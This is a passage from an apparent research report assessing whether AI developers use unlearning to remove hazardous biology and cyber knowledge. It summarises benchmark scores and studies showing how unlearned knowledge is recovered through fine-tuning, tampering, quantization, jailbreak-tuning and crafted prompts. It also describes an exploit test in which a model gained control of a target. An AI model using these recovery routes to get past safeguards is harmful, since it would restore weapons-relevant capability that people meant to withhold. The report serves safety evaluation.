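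A developer's failure to mention unlearning is stronger evidence that it wasn't used when the developer discloses more about its other safeguards. DeepSeek's report on R1 mentions none of the five kinds of safeguard, so it would be odd to conclude anything from its omission of unlearning. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, describe their safeguards at length to justify a release. OpenAI even explains that it trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail together. A company that had removed the hazardous knowledge would have good reason to say so there, since this would strengthen its case for release.

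But even these accounts are incomplete. OpenAI says its safeguards section is a public summary of an internal report and leaves out details that might help attackers. Anthropic covers everything between pretraining and the finished model in one sentence about "substantial post-training and fine-tuning", which could describe almost any method. Either company would probably have mentioned unlearning whole areas of biology, but could more easily have left out a small intervention aimed at a few especially dangerous procedures.

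The shared weights of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are better evidence than a developer's silence. Anthropic's release closely resembles the two-tier scheme that Li and colleagues proposed, but both tiers use the same weights. Any knowledge missing from Fable 5 is therefore missing from Mythos 5 too, which rules out their version of unlearning, at least for this release.

OpenAI's programme for biologists provides similar evidence. It gives vetted organisations access to riskier outputs from what OpenAI calls its "mainline models", so an approved virologist apparently uses the same model as everybody else.

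### Testing a model with its safeguards off

A developer can also test for unlearning indirectly, by switching off the classifiers or using a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the training that makes it refuse. If the model then answers hazardous questions correctly without looking anything up, it either has the knowledge in its weights or can work it out from what is there. Broad and successful unlearning should make the model do poorly on such questions. RMU, for example, reduced scores on WMDP's biology questions to near chance.

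Anthropic says in its summary that "unsafeguarded Mythos 5 can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", where uplift means help beyond what they could do without the model. The statement concerns a threshold Anthropic calls CB-2, which a model meets if it can substitute for the rare experts needed to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 falls short of this threshold, though less clearly than earlier models, but could still speed up an expert team and raise its chances of success.

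Part of the evidence comes from exercises with people. In one, five teams of three used the model to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. The non-expert teams reported moderate to high uplift at most steps, but every plan had critical gaps. In another, six PhD biologists, each paired with a specialist in using language models, designed ways to protect crops from an engineered fungus. Two of the three teams with general microbiologists did better than all three teams with plant-disease specialists. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

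These exercises are weaker evidence of what a model's weights contain than they appear to be. Participants in the biology studies generally had web search and research tools, so some of the knowledge they used may have come from the internet. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model that lacked knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when researchers gave it a textbook or scientific paper. An unlearned model might therefore also provide some uplift if it could search.

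Anthropic also gave the final Mythos 5 a thousand unpublished variants of the protein shell of AAV, a harmless virus used in gene therapy, and asked which would assemble properly. In one condition, the model had no internet access, no specialised protein model and no examples to learn from, yet it did better than a simple use of ESM-2, a model built for proteins. The task draws on dual-use knowledge rather than instructions for making a weapon, but that knowledge is close to what broad unlearning tends to damage. The unlearning method RMU, for example, sharply reduced Zephyr's accuracy on ordinary virology.

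Anthropic thinks a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's unsafeguarded biological capabilities, for example by stealing the weights. Stealing the weights would provide those capabilities only if the weights contain them.

### The same virology test on both flagships

Both companies use VCT, a virology test from the biosecurity group SecureBio, with contributions from the Center for AI Safety. The questions describe problems in a laboratory experiment, sometimes with a picture. In the version OpenAI describes, each question has four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it selects every true one and no false ones. Random guessing would succeed about once in 15 tries at best.

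| Who took the test | Version | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 36 expert virologists, on average | – | 22.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 47% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Earlier helpful-only snapshot | 56% |
| GPT-6 Astra, tested by OpenAI | With refusal training | 55.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, tested by SecureBio | With refusal training, classifiers off, refused questions left out | 57.8% |

Both flagships more than doubled the experts' average. The Astra results are especially useful because the tested version had already been trained to refuse. If OpenAI had also used that stage of training to erase virology knowledge, the loss should have shown up in these results. For Mythos 5, Anthropic used a helpful-only snapshot from earlier in training. It expected the snapshot and the final model to have similar relevant capabilities, but did not compare them directly.

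OpenAI also reports that Astra scored 84.8% on WMDP in ordinary conditions, about four-fifths of the way from guessing to a perfect score. None of the RMU models scored more than 34% on the biology or cybersecurity parts. OpenAI doesn't break its figure down by subject, so the comparison is rough, but the difference is too large for that to matter much.

Refusals complicate scores like these because they count as wrong answers, just as forgotten answers do. OpenAI therefore detects refusals and calculates a second score that treats them all as correct. On a set of 60 questions about the unwritten know-how of laboratory work, Astra scored 63% without this adjustment and 90% with it. The difference is 16 questions that Astra refused to answer in full. The second score is an upper limit, since Astra may have gotten some of those questions wrong, but a reader who saw only the first score might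 have mistaken the refusals for missing knowledge.

SecureBio tested Astra with and without its safeguards. With the safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones. With the classifiers off, it got the highest VCT score SecureBio has recorded so far.

The contrast is even sharper in cybersecurity. Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that asked for a proof-of-concept exploit (working code that demonstrates a security flaw) with standard safeguards, and 92% in the more permissive configuration for vetted defenders. During one exploit test, Astra failed to use the flaw it had been given, but it recalled a different published flaw in the same software, built an attack technique from that, and gained control of the target. OpenAI reports this as a problem with the test, since it suggests that the model had seen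 old vulnerabilities in training. It also means that at least some knowledge useful to attackers was still in the model and usable.

### What the test can miss

High scores make broad unlearning very unlikely, but they can't rule out partial removal. A developer could erase instructions for making one pathogen and leave the rest of virology alone, and scores on VCT or WMDP would hardly change. WMDP also leaves out the most sensitive topics, which a cautious developer might target. To detect a narrow removal, outsiders would need scores on those topics from before and after the training step.

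OpenAI has published something close to a before-and-after comparison, running both Astra and a new helpful-only model on tasks at the edge of biological design. In predicting how mutations change a human protein called SHP2, Astra scored 0.40 and the helpful-only model 0.35. In predicting which bat coronaviruses would enter which mammals' cells, Astra scored 0.42 and the helpful-only model 0.45. If safety training had removed a lot of biological knowledge, the helpful-only model should have scored much higher on both. However, a model can do fairly well on the SHP2 task through data analysis, because it is given about half the measurements and predicts the rest. The comparison also can't detect anything OpenAI removed before the two versions split, because neither would have it.

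A strong model may also reconstruct a lost protocol from ordinary molecular biology, so a correct answer is weaker evidence that the model retained any single fact. But the model would need to know a good deal of virology to do this, so the possibility does little to support the idea that OpenAI or Anthropic has made a model ignorant of virology.

Low scores are much harder to interpret. Anthropic judges that Claude Sonnet 5, another 2026 model, gives limited help to people who couldn't otherwise develop chemical or biological weapons. Sonnet 5 is less capable than Mythos 5, so the limited help doesn't imply that any knowledge was removed. Astra scored 41% on a test of finding errors in published laboratory protocols, below the 54% that OpenAI uses as its mark for strong experts. That could reflect missing knowledge, weak reasoning or hard questions.

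### Exceptions and near cases

Gray Swan, a security company that tests models for both Anthropic and OpenAI, has probably come closest with its Cygnet models. It trained them to disrupt their own internal representations when they start to produce harmful content. The method is similar to RMU, and Casper and colleagues count methods of this kind as unlearning. But Cygnet isn't a leading developer's flagship, and the training was meant to stop harmful outputs, which is closer to suppressing knowledge than removing it.

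IBM has worked on unlearning for business customers, but that isn't evidence that it has released a model with hazardous knowledge unlearned. For Granite 3.3, the IBM model in the survey, Casper and colleagues found a dedicated section on data curation and nothing on tamper-resistant training.

Unlearning personal data or copyrighted text wouldn't count either, even in a flagship, because neither is hazardous knowledge. Success there would still show that the engineering is possible. The obvious example of copyright unlearning is Microsoft's Harry Potter model, which was for research only. OpenAI reports filtering Astra's training data for personal information, but that isn't unlearning because it happens before the model learns anything.

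Two features of the 2026 flagships look a little like unlearning to users. OpenAI trained Astra with a second, stricter refusal boundary that the company can turn on for risky accounts. Astra then refuses to discuss many dual-use topics with those users but still discusses them with others. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 performs about as well as the older Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks because its cyber classifiers hand requests over to that model. Fable 5's more advanced cyber ability is still in its weights. Opus 4.8 also has some hazardous knowledge, since it scored 47% on VCT.

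Anthropic has said that its production models do not use GRAM, an experimental technique related to unlearning that makes chosen knowledge removable.

### What the developers' own frameworks required

Anthropic uses its Responsible Scaling Policy to decide whether a model is safe to release, and OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework. Both policies set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and each company then judges whether its safeguards reduce the resulting risk enough.

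Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as past the CB-1 threshold, and in 2026 it released Fable 5, which has the same weights, behind classifiers and other controls. OpenAI placed Astra, also released in 2026, at its "High" level for biology and chemistry, which means it might give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI's leadership then decided, on the advice of its internal Safety Advisory Group, that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. Neither company required the knowledge to be removed before release. If either policy had included that requirement, the company could not have released its model as it was.

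The thresholds could give a developer a reason to try unlearning. They concern what a model can do before safeguards are added, so a model that had lost its knowledge of pathogens might fall below them and need fewer restrictions. But the developer would have to be sure the knowledge was gone. OpenAI treats its capability scores as a lower bound, partly because further fine-tuning might bring out capabilities its testers didn't see. If a little extra training could restore the knowledge, a low score after unlearning would put the model in too low a risk category.

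OpenAI is now preparing for models that reach "Critical", its next level for biology, at which a model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. It held a two-day workshop with 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders, and says this work added to the list of safeguards it is considering. It hasn't published the list, which may or may not include unlearning.

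## Does the unlearned knowledge come back?

In most published tests, the unlearned knowledge comes back. Retraining the model usually restores most of the accuracy it lost, often after very little training. This counts heavily against unlearning as protection for open-weight models, but the evidence is more mixed for closed ones.

### Hidden knowledge and new knowledge

Suppose a researcher tries to remove virology knowledge from a model by unlearning, then trains the model on some virology papers and finds that it passes a virology exam again. The knowledge may have stayed in the weights and the training made it usable again, or the unlearning may have worked and the papers taught the model the subject afresh. The number of training steps doesn't show which happened, because nobody knows how many steps a model without the knowledge would need.

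Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed an experiment to separate these two explanations. They make a model unlearn a set of facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events, and split the facts at random into two groups. Then they retrain the model on the first group and test it on the second.

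Learning the year of one event doesn't help a model date another. So if retraining a model on one group of unlearned dates also restores its accuracy on a second group, the answers to the second group must still have been in the weights. The retraining works because the unlearning affected both groups in the same way, so reversing its effect on one tends to reverse it on the other.

Deeb and Roger also give an exact definition of removal. Their example is whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the right answer, treated as if it could have been either year, let θ be the model's weights after its original training, and let U be the unlearning procedure. The procedure has fully removed the fact if

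I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Zero means that the unlearned weights would look no different, apart from chance, if the organisation had begun in the other year. Someone with full access to those weights could only guess. Nobody can calculate this quantity directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger use accuracy on the second group after retraining as a stand-in.

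### How much came back

Deeb and Roger applied each of three unlearning methods (RMU, gradient difference and training the model on wrong answers) to four sets of facts. Most of the experiments used Meta's Llama 3 with eight billion parameters.

| Facts | Contents | When the model learned them | Accuracy recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | Events of the 20th century and their dates | Pretraining | At least 88% |
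| MMLU | Exam questions, grouped into subjects with little overlap | Pretraining | At least 88% |
| WMDP-Deduped | WMDP questions, filtered to reduce shared information | Pretraining | At least 88% |
| Random Birthdays | Invented people and their years of birth | Fine-tuning, just before the test | Under 35% for two methods, high for RMU |

In each run, they retrained the model on 628 facts and tested it on another 157. They used ordinary sentences to unlearn the facts but multiple-choice questions to test for them, since a model that has lost a fact should fail in either format. To keep the model useful, they set the strength of the unlearning so that accuracy on other material fell by no more than 5%.

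The figures in the last column are what Deeb and Roger call the recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

Both models get the same retraining, so practice with the question format helps them equally. But the recovery rate somewhat overstates recovery because it includes lucky guesses. Suppose the original model scores 60% on four-option questions and the unlearned model scores 53%. The recovery rate is 88%, but the unlearned model has regained only 80% of the original's lead over random guessing. A model that guessed at random would still have a recovery rate of 42%. Even after correcting for guessing, most of the knowledge had stayed in the weights.

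Unlearning more aggressively didn't solve the problem. When Deeb and Roger applied RMU to the historical dates so aggressively that accuracy on other material dropped to 25%, retraining still brought back much of the lost knowledge. So the need to protect other abilities doesn't explain why the methods failed to remove the facts. They also retrained the Zephyr model that RMU's developers had published and recovered most of its lost accuracy.

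### The birthdays that stayed forgotten

The invented birthdays are the exception. After unlearning by gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the model's accuracy stayed below 35% even after retraining. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% after the same retraining, so the two methods seem to have removed nearly all of the information.

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes to a model, which are easy to reverse. They tested only one set of facts taught by fine-tuning, so this explanation is tentative. If it's right, researchers who teach a model invented facts and then remove them will overestimate how well their method works. A flagship model learns most of its hazardous knowledge in pretraining, and all three methods failed on knowledge learned that way.

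Deeb and Roger also checked whether their test could detect knowledge that was still in a model but hidden one fact at a time. They taught a model random birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half, so the facts had to remain in the first half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, while accuracy on the others was 82%. Retraining quickly raised accuracy on the unlearned birthdays to 83%.

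A good result on the test still wouldn't prove removal. If an unlearning method suppressed each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not bring back the rest. The test also needs separate facts, and many dangerous abilities can't be divided into them. Deeb and Roger had to filter WMDP because some of its questions test skills or draw on the same information. They don't think the design could measure whether a model has lost an ability such as writing code. That leaves out much of what an attacker would want from a model in cybersecurity.

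### Eleven attacks on 65 models

Deeb and Roger tested whether unlearned knowledge was still in the model. Che and colleagues compared ways of extracting it, using their 64 unlearned versions of Llama 3 and one that other researchers had published. Several earlier studies had restored unlearned knowledge with small amounts of further training, but Che and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods against the same eleven attacks.

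Five of the attacks changed only the prompt. The other six tampered with the model itself by altering its activations, removing some of its weights or training it further. Che and colleagues required each attack to work across many questions at once, which makes a higher score more likely to reflect knowledge in the model rather than a trick that forces a particular answer.

The table shows the best version of each method and its scores on WMDP's biology questions. The last column shows the share of lost accuracy that the most effective tampering attack restored, calculated from the other columns and the original model's score of 0.70.

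| Method | Before attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | Lost accuracy restored by tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Difference | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 93% |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 70% |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 84% |
| Representation Noising | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 88% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | All |
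| Representation Rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 91% |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 19% |
| PullBack & proJect | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 85% |

Seven of the eight unlearning methods lost at least 70% of their effect. The tampering attacks, which change a model's weights, were more effective than the best prompt attacks and took less computation.

Che and colleagues' fine-tuning attacks used biology papers from WMDP's own collections, so some of the recovery could be new learning. Deeb and Roger's design rules this out for their own results. But Che and colleagues' attacks undid leading unlearning methods within 16 training steps, and it would be surprising if a model could learn that much biology from scratch so quickly.

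The prompt attacks restored much less accuracy. For five of the methods they raised it by one or two percentage points, and even in the worst case they restored less than a third of what was lost.

### What unlearning does inside the model

*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a post from a 2024 research training programme, offered an early account of how RMU stops a model from using hazardous knowledge that may still be in its weights. When the model reads hazardous text, RMU fills its internal signals with junk, which makes the model incoherent. Removing the junk mostly restored coherence and recovered a significant proportion of the hazardous knowledge, but not all of it, so RMU may also do some deeper damage.

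In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (November 2026), Shone and Dunlap extended this kind of analysis to many more unlearned models as part of the Anthropic Fellows Program. They compared individual neurons before and after unlearning in public models that other researchers had trained to forget WMDP's cybersecurity material.

Shone and Dunlap also changed how they scored the exam. Usually the model picks A, B, C or D, but they compared the probabilities it gave to the full text of each answer. According to Infobae's Spanish-language news report *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026), in 14 of the 23 models the right answer still ranked first on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly, even though these models had seemed to forget when they had to choose a letter.

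A model could do fairly well on this measure without knowing the subject if the right answers happened to have the most natural wording. The experiments on neurons are better evidence. In some of the models, Shone and Dunlap reset a small group of altered neurons to their earlier state, and the lost answers returned. Resetting randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) reports in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！* (2026) that resetting a few dozen neurons out of about 460,000 was enough in several models.

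Resetting neurons requires the original model for comparison, and anyone who has the original doesn't need the unlearned copy. Resetting is therefore useful for diagnosing unlearning but is not much of an attack. If resetting a few dozen neurons brings an answer back, the rest of the network must still contain most of what the model needs to produce it.

Shone and Dunlap describe two ways in which unlearning lowers the scores. In one, seen in the methods that do best on the standard exam, unlearning acts like a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. The trigger here is cybersecurity text. After unlearning, certain neurons fire 20 to 100 times more strongly on such text and stay weak on everything else. This adds noise that disrupts the calculation of the answer but leaves other subjects mostly unaffected.

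The second mechanism appears in models unlearned with gradient ascent (training that raises the model's error on the forget set), the related methods NPO and SimNPO, or Tamper Attack Resistance. These models seem to compute the answer in their middle layers and suppress it near the last layer. According to 凤凰网, the affected neurons were already active on all kinds of text, and unlearning typically made them 3 to 50 times stronger. This would explain why the damage spreads to subjects unrelated to cybersecurity.

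Both mechanisms fit suppression better than removal. They also suggest that the standard exam favors suppression. Infobae reports that Shone and Dunlap think a technique that really erased hazardous knowledge might do badly on current tests, because that knowledge is connected to other subjects and erasing it could damage the model's grasp of them too. A backdoor avoids this damage because it leaves the knowledge in place.

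Falling short on one measure doesn't show that the other nine models have lost their knowledge. Shone and Dunlap tested public research models, not Anthropic's commercial systems, and did not measure whether any of the 14 could help someone carry out an attack.

### Recovery without retraining

People can undo unlearning without meaning to. Quantization is a common form of compression that stores each of a model's weights with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16, so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Che and colleagues cite a finding by Zhang and colleagues (2025) that quantizing a model can undo its unlearning.

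Compressing a model after unlearning can bring the knowledge back, likely because unlearning often changes each weight only slightly. Suppose it moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, and the compressed format can store only multiples of 0.1. Both numbers round to 0.5, so the change disappears. If this happens to enough weights, the compressed model behaves much like the original. A developer that compresses its models to serve them more cheaply would therefore need to test for the hazardous knowledge again after compression.

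Prompts can also recover what a model seems to have forgotten. Microsoft researchers reported a controlled study of this in November 2026, *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026). Standard tests can suggest that a model has forgotten specific information, but the researchers got different results when they changed the questions and used strategic prompts. The team, which included researchers from UMass, recovered the facts in up to 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026).

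The 84.3% is a maximum, so we can't infer much about a typical case from it. The study also tested forgotten facts, not weapons knowledge. A short fact is probably easier to extract from a model than a long technical procedure, which one wrong step can ruin. But the result matters for closed models because the researchers used only prompts, which any customer can send.

People also seem to be better than automated attacks at recovering unlearned knowledge. Deeb and Roger cite a study in which hand-crafted jailbreaks recovered harmful information from a model unlearned with RMU that had resisted many automated jailbreaks. They also explain that linear probes had found little in RMU models because a probe can only find information that shows up in the activations, and the weights may contain more.

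### Training a model to resist tampering

Some researchers have tried to make unlearning survive further training. Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR), the method that held up best in Che and colleagues' tests, simulates attacks during unlearning. The developer repeatedly fine-tunes the model as an attacker might, then adjusts the starting weights so that the same fine-tuning recovers less of the unlearned knowledge.

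TAR resists tampering to some extent. The best attack raised its biology score only from 0.28 to 0.36, while every other method reached at least 0.57 under attack. But the model was barely usable, and some of the resistance may come from this general damage, since a model that can't write a coherent paragraph is harder to repair. Shone and Dunlap's results are consistent with this. According to 凤凰网, TAR made some generally active neurons hundreds of times stronger.

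TAR also protects best against the kinds of fine-tuning its developers simulated. Deeb and Roger note that in the developers' own paper, TAR fails against a very common kind of fine-tuning that takes less compute.

Another defence, Representation Noising, adds noise to a model's internal representations of harmful material so that fine-tuning can recover less of it. Deeb and Roger retrained a model supplied by the method's developers. They tried more training settings than usual and matched the accuracy they got by fine-tuning the original model. Che and colleagues restored 88% of the lost accuracy in their own version.

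A defence can look strong simply because its testers didn't try hard to break it. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, helped build a benchmark called TamperBench to address this. It tests 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of attack and searches systematically for the most effective attack settings. According to the summary in FAR.AI's *All Publications*, dated February 2026, the most severe attack was generally jailbreak-tuning, which fine-tunes a model on jailbreaks, and a method called Triplet was the strongest of the defences that developers apply when training a model to behave safely. This ranking doesn't show that Triplet would keep hazardous knowledge out of reach.

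No training method can stop someone with the weights, suitable texts and enough computing power from teaching a model a subject, whether or not the model ever knew it. If one open-weight model is unusually hard to retrain, the attacker can pick another of similar ability. Tamper resistance can therefore make an attack harder, but only as hard as using the easiest alternative. That could still be worthwhile for a model well ahead of its open-weight competitors.

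### Open-weight models

For open-weight models, these results rule out unlearning as the main safeguard, because anyone can download the model, train it a little and get most of the knowledge back. Only one person has to do this, since they can then publish the restored version for everyone else.

Unlearning makes little difference if a developer bases its release decision on what a model can do after harmful fine-tuning, which OpenAI tested on its open-weight model gpt-oss. In Che and colleagues' experiments, the original Llama 3 scored 0.71 after the best tampering attack, and seven of the eight unlearned versions scored between 0.57 and 0.71. The developer would still have to treat the unlearned model as nearly as dangerous as the original.

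Brittleness alone doesn't explain why developers rarely ship unlearning, because refusal training is brittle too and developers of open-weight models still use it. Che and colleagues cite a study in which fine-tuning on as few as ten examples was enough to jailbreak GPT-3.5. Unlearning could still keep hazardous knowledge from people who use an open-weight model without modifying it, which probably includes most users.

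Brittleness explains why developers don't rely on unlearning to make an open-weight release safe, but it doesn't fully explain why they don't add it to their other safeguards. For that, they would also have to think that the drawbacks of unlearning outweigh this limited protection.

### Closed-weight models

An attacker who can't change a closed model's weights has three ways to exploit brittle unlearning.

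**Fine-tuning services** let customers train a model on their own data through the developer's website or programming interface. The developer of a closed model can refuse to offer this for its flagship, or check the data customers upload. Che and colleagues found that training on biology papers behaved differently from every other kind of attack, while training on ordinary Wikipedia text behaved more like some of the prompt attacks. This suggests the most effective training data would also be the easiest to spot, although a careful attacker might disguise it. The developer could also repeat the unlearning after each customer's training, as the WMDP team proposed.

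Anyone who steals a closed model's weights can modify them as freely as those of an open model. Unlearning would add very little protection in that case, because a state that can steal a flagship model can certainly afford to retrain it. But theft also defeats classifiers and refusal training, so the risk of theft is no reason to prefer them to unlearning.

Prompts are the most important route to recovering unlearned knowledge, because every customer can use them, but the evidence on them conflicts. Che and colleagues' five prompt attacks recovered little. The Microsoft team recovered a great deal in its most successful tests, and the hand-crafted jailbreaks also defeated RMU. The differences could come from the attackers' skill, the unlearning method or the kind of knowledge involved. Nobody has published a test on an unlearned flagship, so it isn't clear which results would hold for one.

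In experiments by Che and colleagues, fine-tuning attacks recovered more knowledge than even the best prompt attacks. A closed developer could therefore fine-tune its own unlearned model before release and treat the result as a cautious estimate of what prompts might extract. With current methods, most of the knowledge would return, so the developer couldn't safely tell regulators or the public that it was gone.

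Anthropic has had good reason to know about these problems. Deeb and Roger's paper lists Roger's affiliation as Anthropic, although he did the work at Redwood Research, and Shone and Dunlap worked in an Anthropic programme. But neither publication explains why Anthropic's products use other safeguards, so any claim that these findings were the reason is an inference.

For a closed model without a fine-tuning service, that inference is fairly weak. Unlearning would be useful there if it made hazardous answers harder to get with prompts, even if retraining could undo it. Refusal training and classifiers also fail against some jailbreaks. In Che and colleagues' tests, every unlearned model kept at least two-thirds of its protection against the best prompt attack. A developer that expected similar results on its flagship would have a reason to add unlearning to its other safeguards, unless it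 harmed legitimate uses too much or cost too much to maintain.

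## How much useful capability does unlearning remove?

Unlearning hazardous knowledge usually reduces a model's general ability only slightly, but it can remove much of what the model knows about harmless related subjects. For example, a model that has unlearned dangerous virology tends to do badly on ordinary virology too. Overall test scores barely change because they average a few large losses with results from many subjects that the unlearning didn't affect.

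### How an average hides a local loss

MMLU, the exam that unlearning researchers commonly use to check for side effects, covers 57 subjects. Suppose a model scores 60% on every subject, and unlearning then takes 30 points off two of them. If each subject counts equally, the average falls by

(2 × 30) / 57 ≈ 1.05 points

The overall score drops only slightly, from 60% to about 59%, but the loss is large for someone who uses the model only for one of the two damaged subjects. The model now scores 30% on that subject, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

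RMU produced much the same pattern. The table shows Li and colleagues' scores before and after unlearning for the two subjects closest to the forget sets and for the broader fields around them.

| MMLU subject | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| Computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |
| College biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
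| College computer science | 50.0 → 49.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |
| All subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

Zephyr's virology score fell from 27 points above guessing to less than one point above. It had started fairly close to GPT-4, which had the best result in the comparison at only 58.2%. Yi-34B lost 38 points in computer security. If all subjects were weighted equally, virology and computer security alone would account for about 0.8 of the one point that Zephyr lost overall, so the other 55 subjects combined hardly changed.

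Li and colleagues concluded that RMU unlearns too much. They attributed this to the retain set of Wikipedia articles, which gives the method no information about how to distinguish hazardous virology from ordinary virology. The older methods they tested were no more precise. LLMU, for instance, lowered Zephyr's score by only 4 points on hazardous biology but by 15 points on ordinary virology.

Some of the loss was intentional. WMDP's biology section has 228 questions on viral vectors, which are viruses that scientists modify to carry genes into cells. Li and colleagues acknowledged that this research has significant benefits for gene therapy but thought the general public would gain little from access to it. For cybersecurity, they gathered forget texts by searching for terms such as "fuzzing", "network sniffing" and "red team", then had a language model keep only passages with detailed offensive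 content. Defenders routinely use fuzzing, which means feeding a program odd inputs to see whether it breaks, and red teams, which attack their own employer's systems to find weaknesses.

### Searching for knowledge holes

Exam scores by subject are still a fairly coarse measure. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) looked for specific harmless questions that a model could answer before unlearning but not after. A question counted as a knowledge hole if it was valid, the original model answered it well, the unlearned model answered it badly, and the forget set didn't contain the answer.

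They generated questions in two ways. For questions adjacent to the forgotten topic, they had a language model pick keywords from the forget texts and write harmless questions around them. If a forget text explains how to mix two chemicals into a bomb, an adjacent question might ask about mixing ingredients in cooking. For RMU, they took five keywords from each of 200 texts in WMDP's biology collection, producing 1,000 questions. GPT-4o mini then removed invalid questions and any that could be answered from the forget texts, leaving 105.

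For what they call latent knowledge, which may lie further from the topic, Ko and colleagues trained a second model to hunt for failures. This model writes a question, the unlearned model answers it, and a judge model assigns a reward:

J(q, r) = valid(q) × [10 × gibberish(r) + (1 − gibberish(r)) × c(q, r)]

Here q is the question, r is the answer, valid(q) and gibberish(r) are each 1 or 0, and c(q, r) runs from 0 to 9, with higher values for worse answers. A nonsense question scores 0, and a sensible question that makes the unlearned model produce gibberish scores the full 10. The question-writing model also received bonuses for varying its wording and subject matter, so that it wouldn't keep repeating one successful question. Ko and colleagues kept the questions that scored 10, filtered them as before and removed near-duplicates.

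The study tested four unlearning methods: RMU, GAKL, LLMU and NPOGD. For RMU, it used the unlearned Zephyr model that the method's developers had published. It applied the other three to Mistral-7B-Instruct, with a forget set of 50 harmful exchanges about subjects such as drugs and weapons. GAKL and LLMU both train the model to get the forget set wrong, while NPOGD treats the forget set as examples of answers to avoid. A judge model graded every answer from 1 to 10, where 1 usually meant an incomplete or unintelligible answer.

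| Method | Adjacent questions, average grade | Adjacent answers graded 1 after unlearning | Latent questions, average grade | Latent answers graded 1 after unlearning | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 7.8 → 4.5 | 45.7% | 7.7 → 1.0 | 98.7% | 0.585 → 0.574 |
| GAKL | 7.3 → 2.3 | 75.2% | 6.1 → 1.1 | 89.4% | 0.535 → 0.516 |
| LLMU | 7.3 → 3.5 | 38.5% | 5.9 → 1.1 | 89.4% | 0.535 → 0.512 |
| NPOGD | 7.3 → 3.7 | 31.7% | 6.2 → 1.2 | 82.3% | 0.535 → 0.536 |

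The 98.7% figure covers 75 questions that Ko and colleagues selected because the unlearned model had failed on them. It shows that a search can find harmless questions the model fails on, but not that the model fails on nearly every harmless question.

The adjacent questions are a better guide to what a customer might experience, because the researchers wrote them without looking at the unlearned model's answers. The questions covered subjects such as cancer biology, food safety, vaccine development and preparing for public health emergencies. Nearly half of the RMU model's answers received the lowest possible grade.

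The true loss near the forget set may be even larger. The biology papers in WMDP's collection contain plenty of harmless material, and the filter removed any question answerable from those papers. If the collection defines COVID-19, for example, a harmless question about that definition doesn't count as a hole, even if the unlearned model can no longer answer it.

RMU's damage stayed in one area, with nearly all of its latent questions about viruses, vaccines, diagnostics and treatments. Its model produced gibberish when asked how virology relates to molecular biology and medicine. The other three methods failed on a much odder range of subjects. Asked how to tell whether a mushroom is edible, GAKL's model repeated the word "here", and NPOGD's model couldn't explain how to catch a butterfly. These three methods used a small, narrow retain set of 817 questions about common misconceptions,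 so a developer with more data could probably do better.

### The price of the last few harmful answers

Ko and colleagues also saved LLMU's model at several points during unlearning. At step 600, it still gave harmful answers to two of the 50 prompts in the forget set, and its average grade on adjacent questions was 7.0, close to the original model's 7.3. At step 740, it gave no harmful answers, but its grade on adjacent questions had dropped to 3.4, so removing the last two harmful answers caused nearly all of the decline.

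This result comes from only one method on one small forget set, and it varies between runs. When the researchers repeated the unlearning with gentler training of the whole model, the adjacent grade averaged about 5.2 across three attempts, with a wide spread. Still, the result suggests that a developer may be able to suppress most of a topic with little loss of useful capability, but lose a great deal by removing the topic completely. For weapons knowledge, a developer would want nearly complete removal.

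Repairing the holes didn't work well either. When Ko and colleagues trained LLMU's model on the questions it had failed, its grade on adjacent questions recovered fully, but it also went back to giving harmful answers to 10% or 90% of the forget set, depending on the type of training. They then added the failed questions to the retain set and unlearned again from the start. Over three rounds, the adjacent grade went from 3.5 to 6.1, then 2.4, then 4.7, and each round created new holes.

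### Why forgetting and retaining have to generalise differently

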